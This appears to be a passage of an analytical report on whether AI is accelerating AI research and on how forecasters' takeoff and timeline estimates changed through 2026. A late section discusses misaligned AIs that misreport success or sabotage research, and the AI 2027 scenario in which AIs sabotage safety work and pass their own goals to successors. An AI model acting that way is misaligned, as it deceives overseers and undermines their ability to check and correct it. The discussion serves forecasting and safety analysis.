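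Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted progress best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in training.

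A feedback loop should eventually make the trend curve upwards, whereas a new training method could produce one break followed by steady progress. The Epoch results favour a single break followed by steady progress up to April 2026, but they don't rule out an upward curve, because several such curves predicted almost as well.

Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. On either estimate, the rate of progress roughly doubled when AI agents were too weak to do much research, so AI help isn't needed to explain a doubling.

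The blogger nostalgebraist used this history to question METR's explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The 2024 break in the industry's trend had been a break in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which benefited its models later than OpenAI's.

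This is a strong objection to any argument based on the doubling alone. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in 2025. METR answers that AI is now the main reason the fast pace has continued, but Cotra noted that Anthropic had redacted the reasons for this view. OpenAI kept up its own faster pace after 2024 without much help from agents, so the year that Anthropic's pace has lasted is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is sustaining it.

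METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers is harder to explain in this way. If METR compared the same periods as it did for Anthropic, most of the earlier period came after OpenAI's break, so some further acceleration remains, though much less than 1.9 times.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's visit, Todd suggested two other explanations for Anthropic's progress. The company might have been catching up after lagging on Epoch's index, or it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use. METR used its access to internal data to reject faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration, but catching up remains a possible explanation.

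Epoch's researchers warned that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR similarly limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. Both findings are therefore stronger evidence about AI's progress at coding than about research taste, which the AI Futures Project's fast takeoff mainly depends on.

### More computing power for experiments

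Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings when he first wrote an explanation of its assessment, but later became less convinced. In the November essay arguing against superintelligence in 2027, he pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas.

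Tadepalli used a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. Doubling experimental compute makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast, which Tadepalli converted to 1.24 times for overall progress. Dividing METR's twofold acceleration by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for everything else, including AI. A chip surplus large enough to double experimental compute would therefore explain about a third of the acceleration.

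A few days later, Tadepalli (2026) went further in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimating AI's share of the acceleration at below 50% after accounting for the extra computing power. By the same arithmetic, half of a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used.

Tadepalli inferred the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Chips may have been too scarce for Anthropic to buy as many as it wanted. It is also debatable whether extra chips count as a separate cause if a company buys them because AI made its researchers more productive. But the distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If Anthropic needed far more compute for experiments to keep its researchers useful, its experience would partly support Erdil's view that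 a shortage of experiments holds research back.

### How much faster the researchers work

The other weak point is the reported speedup of 12 times. Anthropic's staff gave this figure through emoji reactions in an informal Slack poll, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspected that people remember the tasks on which AI helped most. For example, writing the explanation of METR's assessment took eight hours instead of perhaps a full working week, but that was one burst of work. People might also say "12 times" more readily than "1,100% more productive".

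Tadepalli tested such claims by asking what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best AI models. In Greenblatt's model, the two losses are about equally bad when compute falls to 1/11 of its original level, because 11 to the power 0.45 is about the same as 7 to the power 0.55. Anthropic should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Tadepalli doubted that many people at Anthropic would agree.

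The median OpenAI researcher is willing to give up 30% of computing power or 40% of staff, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli calculated that this would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but expected the true figure to be somewhat higher.

The comparison is useful because a choice between resources is harder to exaggerate than a multiple. But OpenAI asked what people would give up to use its latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that could already do a good deal of coding, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 provided. They also come from a different company, so they can't show that Anthropic's staff were wrong about themselves. The range from 1.3 to 12 is consistent with almost any view of how much AI was helping.

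### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

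This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because it separates writing code from making progress. A company can have AI write most of its code and still gain little if people have to decide what to write and check the result. Barnett and Erdil had drawn a similar lesson from earlier programming tools. The AI Futures Project could answer that the multiplier of 5 in *AI 2027* applies only when AI does all the coding much faster than people, which was not yet true at Google DeepMind.

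Tadepalli also cited the success of Google DeepMind's newer models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon. Six months earlier, the company had seemed far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind, but Google's public models caught up. Tadepalli acknowledged that a gap between internal models probably remained. Google could also have caught up by learning from what the leaders had done and by using its ample computing power, so its progress doesn't show that AI gave the leaders little help.

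The company's account then changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping to build its successors, which is much broader than an intelligence explosion. The steady index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it covers an earlier period, and AI could have become more useful since. Google DeepMind is therefore a counterexample to the claim that AI had doubled the pace of progress everywhere by October, but only weak evidence against the claim that it was about to do so.

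### What a speedup this early can test

METR's finding bears most directly on the second premise of the AI Futures Project's argument, that automation makes software progress many times faster. On Cotra's assumptions, an overall AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times means software is improving about 2 to 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. *AI 2027* gave the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. Anthropic seems to have reached nearly half that multiplier while people were still essential, which is more than either group expected from partial automation.

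The same result is weak evidence about whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration later. Davidson's formula for combining labour and experimental compute shows why. The table gives the labour speedup needed for software progress to be 2.4 times as fast if experimental compute stays on its old trend. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| How well labour replaces compute | Highest possible speed of software progress | Labour speedup needed to reach 2.4 times |
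|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, equal weights | no limit | 6 times |
| ρ = −0.2, equal weights | 32 times | 7 times |
| ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 6 times | 9 times |
| ρ = −0.4, two-thirds of the weight on compute | 2.8 times | 230 times |

An informal poll can't distinguish a labour speedup of 6 from one of 9, even though the first row allows an explosion and the third rules out most of *AI 2027*. At a speedup of 2.4, a company approaching a ceiling of 6 looks much like one with no ceiling.

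The last row is different because it requires a 230-fold labour speedup, and nobody at Anthropic reported anything close to that. METR's result therefore counts against the lowest ceilings, but only if Tadepalli is wrong about experimental compute. If the overall AI-driven factor were 1.4, software would improve about 1.8 times as fast, and the last row would require only about a 12-fold labour speedup.

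The best public evidence for the fourth premise, that each milestone brings a larger speedup, is the rise in the AI Futures Project's estimates from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 in November. A feedback loop in its early stages would produce a rise that fast, but rapid adoption of better coding tools could too. Lorica and Mowshowitz both reported that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This part of METR's assessment most directly contradicts the Epoch researchers who expect compute to slow progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

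The third premise, about how much research separates one milestone from the next, remains almost untested. In the *AI 2027* calculation, 114 of the 118 years of human work come after the SAR. Anthropic could keep doubling its pace for some time before its experience showed whether those later steps require anywhere near that much work. As Tadepalli observed, its speedup is no evidence about how quickly a SAR would become a TED-AI.

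## How the forecasts moved and what each side conceded

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Erdil all shortened their timelines over 2025 and 2026, although Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened theirs first. Their views on takeoff speed, or how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research, changed less and in both directions. The first table lists what the two sides have said about takeoff speed.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
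|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence with a fixed stock of chips | Median of about a year |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Algorithmic progress goes ten times faster for at least a few months, while computing power at most doubles, within ten years | About 10% |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, whenever the coder arrives | 30% |
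| February 2026 | Ho | Software efficiency improves by more than five orders of magnitude in a year, once AI has automated AI research | About 15% |
| November 2026 | Erdil | A software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same event, as Erdil described Kokotajlo's view | Over 50% |

### Why the percentages don't line up

Erdil's estimate of the chance of a software-only singularity seems to have risen steeply, from 10% over ten years (about 1% a year) to 10–20% over three years (about 3.5–7% a year). But these averages are misleading, because in 2025 he presumably put little of his 10% on the first few years, when AI would be least able to do research.

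His 2026 forecast covers three years that fall within the ten years of his 2025 forecast, so in 2025 he could not have given the same event more than a 10% chance of happening in those three years. His new range is 10% to 20%. He has probably become less sceptical, but the figures don't show by how much.

Erdil also changed the definition of the event he was forecasting. He told Patel in November 2026 that he meant a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, apart from data the AIs generate themselves. As a loose example, he suggested ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace and twice the pace he required in 2025.

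Patel's written summary used yet another event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. It put Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Since 2029 was about 25 months away, Erdil's 20% would be roughly 10% a year.

Ho's test differs from the other two. The next table applies all three tests to invented takeoffs, using Ho's estimate that software normally improves tenfold a year.

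| Invented takeoff | Software progress in one year | Erdil's 2025 test | Ho's test | Erdil's 2026 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times the normal pace all year | 6 orders of magnitude | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 10 times the normal pace for four months, then normal | 4 orders of magnitude | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 20 times the normal pace for six months, then normal | 10.5 orders of magnitude | Passes | Passes | Passes |

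Two people could therefore expect exactly the same takeoff and report different probabilities of an "explosion".

Another difference is that Ho's 15% assumes AI has already automated AI research, whereas Erdil's 10–20% also depends on whether that happens in time. If automated AI research within three years is 80% likely, Ho's 15% becomes 12%, which is within Erdil's range. On the same assumption, someone who puts the overall chance of an explosion above 50%, as Kokotajlo does, would need to think one at least 63% likely once research is automated. But if Erdil thinks automated research within three years is only 30% likely, his figures imply a 33–67% chance of an explosion afterwards, and he and Kokotajlo would mostly disagree about dates. Erdil himself said the main difference was how much each of them believed in the software-only singularity.

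### The dates

The forecasts of when AI will reach a given level also refer to different events.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median of about 2027 |
| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can do literally everything a remote worker does | About 2045 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| Before April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median of early 2032 |
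| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median of January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, unless companies or governments slow down |
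| November 2026 | The same group | TED-AI by the end of 2027 | 35–65% |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil gave the date of 2045 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It matches his essay from the same month, which gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate remote work and about a 30% chance that it would automate all remote work within ten years. By November 2026 his median date was five years earlier than it had been.

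Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If a software-only singularity would bring full automation with it, his figures imply a 10–20% chance of full automation in the three years to late 2029 and a 30–40% chance in the roughly 11 years after that. At 20%, each of the first three years is more than twice as likely to bring full automation as a typical year in the 2030s. This makes sense if he sees a modest chance of an explosion soon and otherwise expects a much longer wait.

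Forecasters within the AI Futures Project also disagreed widely in ways their medians don't show. In August, Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which each forecaster saw a 10% and a 90% chance of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland therefore gave a 10% chance that companies would still need human programmers more than 40 years later. Halstead was in between, with a median of January 2029 and a 90% date in 2050.

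All three forecasts assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible, so laws, pauses and other deliberate delays would push the dates back. A fair comparison with Erdil's median has to allow for this assumption.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's timelines has narrowed in years, but the ratio between them has not shrunk. Erdil recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that in the 2023 debate his timelines were about three times as long as Cotra's, and hers about three times as long as Kokotajlo's, which made his about nine times as long as Kokotajlo's. In November 2026 Kokotajlo expected the decisive events in about a year and Erdil in about 13, a ratio of more than ten.

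### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Lifland told Filan that the team began working on what became *AI 2027* in early 2024. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median at the time. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, meaning tasks with a great many steps, and that developers mainly needed to train it on those. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median had moved later.

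The team didn't rewrite the story to match. According to Lifland, moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have been a lot of work. The takeoff supplement came late in the project. It influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but otherwise mostly explained the team's reasoning. It therefore supports the one-year figure less strongly than it would if the team had done the calculation first and based the story on it.

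The dates moved later again during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder alone was late 2029, more than two and a half years after the scenario's date for the superhuman coder. But in April, the AI Futures Project moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier.

Most of that change came from METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI can complete at a given success rate. New models had continued the fast trend, and METR had released an updated test that showed faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

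Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, he reduced the task length to one year. At a steady doubling time of four months, this brings the forecast forward by a little over six months, about a third of the total change. This part of the update deserves less confidence than the part based on new measurements because it depended on his impression of a model.

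In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers. They assumed that the excess speedup, meaning the speedup minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

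The next table changes one of the first two numbers at a time and keeps the 20.

| Speedup in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times, the top of METR's range in an earlier study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times, the bottom of that range | 5 months | April 2030 |
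| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 10 months | Early 2030 |

METR thought its own estimates were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it. Even the lowest estimate delays the automated coder by only about two years. The doubling time matters just as much, but the evidence for it is weaker. That evidence comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues thought the employees probably exaggerated, but pointed out that a constant exaggeration would affect the trend less than the level.

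They also made a forecast based on revenue, which gave a similar date to the other two methods. They found this somewhat encouraging. But time horizons, coding speed and revenue all reflect the rapid improvement of coding agents, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between unrelated evidence would be.

The group also estimated how fast events were moving compared with its scenario, *AI 2027*. The estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace in April and 70–90% by August. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's August median.

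Lifland changed his forecast much more than Kokotajlo did in the November update. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the automated coder had been January 2030. He now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, at least two years before that date, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Takeoff speed moved separately

The forecast dates and takeoff speeds sometimes moved in opposite directions. In April, the AI Futures Project made minor changes that slightly sped up Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff. In August, his forecast date for the automated coder moved forward again, but the group changed its model in a way that made very fast takeoffs less likely.

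The change concerned training, which the earlier model had not simulated. A better algorithm doesn't make AIs more capable until a company trains one with it. If a takeoff requires ten rounds of improvement, each followed by a month of training, it takes at least ten months, even if the AIs find each improvement in an afternoon. They might shorten the training or combine several improvements in one run, so a takeoff within a year is still possible, but the time needed for training makes a takeoff of only a few weeks much harder to believe.

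Less than two weeks earlier, in his interview with Filan, Lifland had criticised the calculation behind the *AI 2027* takeoff. He still took a fast takeoff seriously, but no longer relied on the original argument that it would take about a year.

### The November 2026 conversation

Patel had expected a debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil and was surprised by how much they agreed. He began by asking why Erdil thought extreme superintelligence within a few years was unlikely. Erdil said that the available evidence did not justify high credence in a software-only singularity. He did not say that extreme superintelligence that soon was impossible or that current AI was unimpressive.

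Kokotajlo answered that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would probably accelerate a great deal after that, but acknowledged some uncertainty. As it accelerated, he expected current limitations such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly".

They disagree about the second step, because Erdil thinks a shortage of data could stop the acceleration before it removes such limitations. Faster research in 2026 doesn't show which of them is right, because AI still needed far more data than people did.

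Their predictions for 2027 were far apart. Patel wrote that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year, but this doesn't imply near certainty. If full automation of AI research in 2027 is only slightly more likely than not, and a large acceleration afterwards is uncertain, then superintelligence by that route in 2027 is at most slightly more than 50% likely, and probably less.

Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In 2025 he had used an AI stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game as an example of how far AI was from practical competence. Both new predictions involve perception, movement and long sequences of action, which should be hard for machines according to Moravec's paradox. Evidently, someone can expect rapid progress on these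 and still think full automation is more than a decade away.

Some of these predictions will test the disagreement better than others. Superintelligence in 2027 would prove Erdil wrong about the pace, but an AI that can beat every game on Steam would fit both views. If 2027 passed without superintelligence, Kokotajlo could reasonably say he had always thought 2028 or 2029 possible.

#### Verifiability and misalignment

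They also discussed whether AI research is verifiable, meaning whether there is a quick and reliable way to tell good research from bad. This affects how much we should infer from AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. Experiments with a clear score are almost as easy to check, but choices of research direction are harder.

If most progress comes from improvements that are easy to check, AI should become very good at research soon, which supports Kokotajlo's date. Otherwise, AI might do most of the routine work but still lack the judgement that a fast takeoff requires.

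The two sides also discussed the idea that misalignment itself would slow recursive self-improvement. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those of the people who built it, might do careless research, report success when it has failed, or sabotage the work. People would have to check what it did. If checking took a twentieth as long as doing the research themselves, research could never go more than 20 times faster, however fast the AIs were.

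In *AI 2027*, as Lifland described it to Filan, misalignment slows progress only if people decide to act on it. The company finds signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to continue. In the ending where the company continues, the AIs keep improving themselves and pass their own goals on to their successors. This assumes that the AIs can solve the alignment problem their developers failed to solve. If they can't, they might have their own reasons not to build something more powerful than themselves.

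Misalignment could also slow AI progress, independently of any limits on chips or data. It would slow progress most if AIs were misaligned enough to need checking but not capable enough to hide their misalignment. A company that didn't notice the problem, or feared losing its lead, might not slow down at all.

#### Where they agreed

Both men thought the difference between 20% and something over 50% was not huge. They thought that even at Erdil's probability, society needed to think seriously about how AI might transform the world and have a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well would require a global treaty.

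Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about when to act. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. This fits his median forecast of 2040, which probably leaves time to pause later, when people understand the danger better. Kokotajlo expected that misaligned AIs would probably be in control within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. If he is right about takeoff speed, clearer evidence could come too late to act on.

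Patel said another important crux was how they expected future AIs to treat people. This is partly separate from takeoff speed but connected to it. Current AIs mostly seem nice, which is more reassuring if their successors change gradually enough for people to notice a problem than if ten years of changes happen in six months.

### Concessions and changes of forecast

A forecaster can change a date because something unexpected happened without giving up any part of the argument. A concession is different, because it admits a weakness in the argument or accepts that part of the other side's case might be right. Both sides have made several:

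- In his April 2025 essay, Erdil called his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong". He thought that if they failed, one was about as likely as not.
- In February 2026, Ho wrote for Epoch AI that compute bottlenecks were not strong enough to rule out an explosion. Ho thought automated research would definitely speed up progress and saw "quite a lot of room for disagreement" about how much.
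- In July 2026, Denain and Ho accepted that AI could quite plausibly improve very fast after automating AI research.
- When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo said he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on the date of automated coding.
- In August 2026, Lifland told Filan that human-only years had been the biggest weakness of the *AI 2027* takeoff calculation.
- Later that month, Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had left out the training needed to apply software improvements.
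- In November 2026, Kokotajlo told Patel that he was not certain full automation of AI research would cause a large acceleration.

Erdil's concession was in the essay from the beginning, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind, but it does make his 10% look low. If a singularity had about a 50% chance when his arguments failed and no chance when they held, 10% implied only about a 20% chance that they would fail, which is low for arguments he considered weak. His estimate may have been this low partly because it also allowed for AI not being able to do the research within ten years.

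In the essay, Ho considered an explosion less likely than before, but conceded the possibility that a very large number of brilliant AI researchers would find improvements that people had missed.

The slower takeoff in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model came mostly from changes in method, so it was closer to a concession than to a response to events. The earlier dates in April and November 2026 were mainly responses to new evidence about coding and research at AI companies, and did not require anyone to accept an argument from the other side.

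Erdil's move from 2045 to 2040 is harder to classify. By November 2026 he thought a software-only singularity was at least as likely within a much shorter period as he had previously thought it was over the longer one, but he still didn't think there was enough evidence for it. So he had become more worried about being wrong, but had not accepted Kokotajlo's argument.
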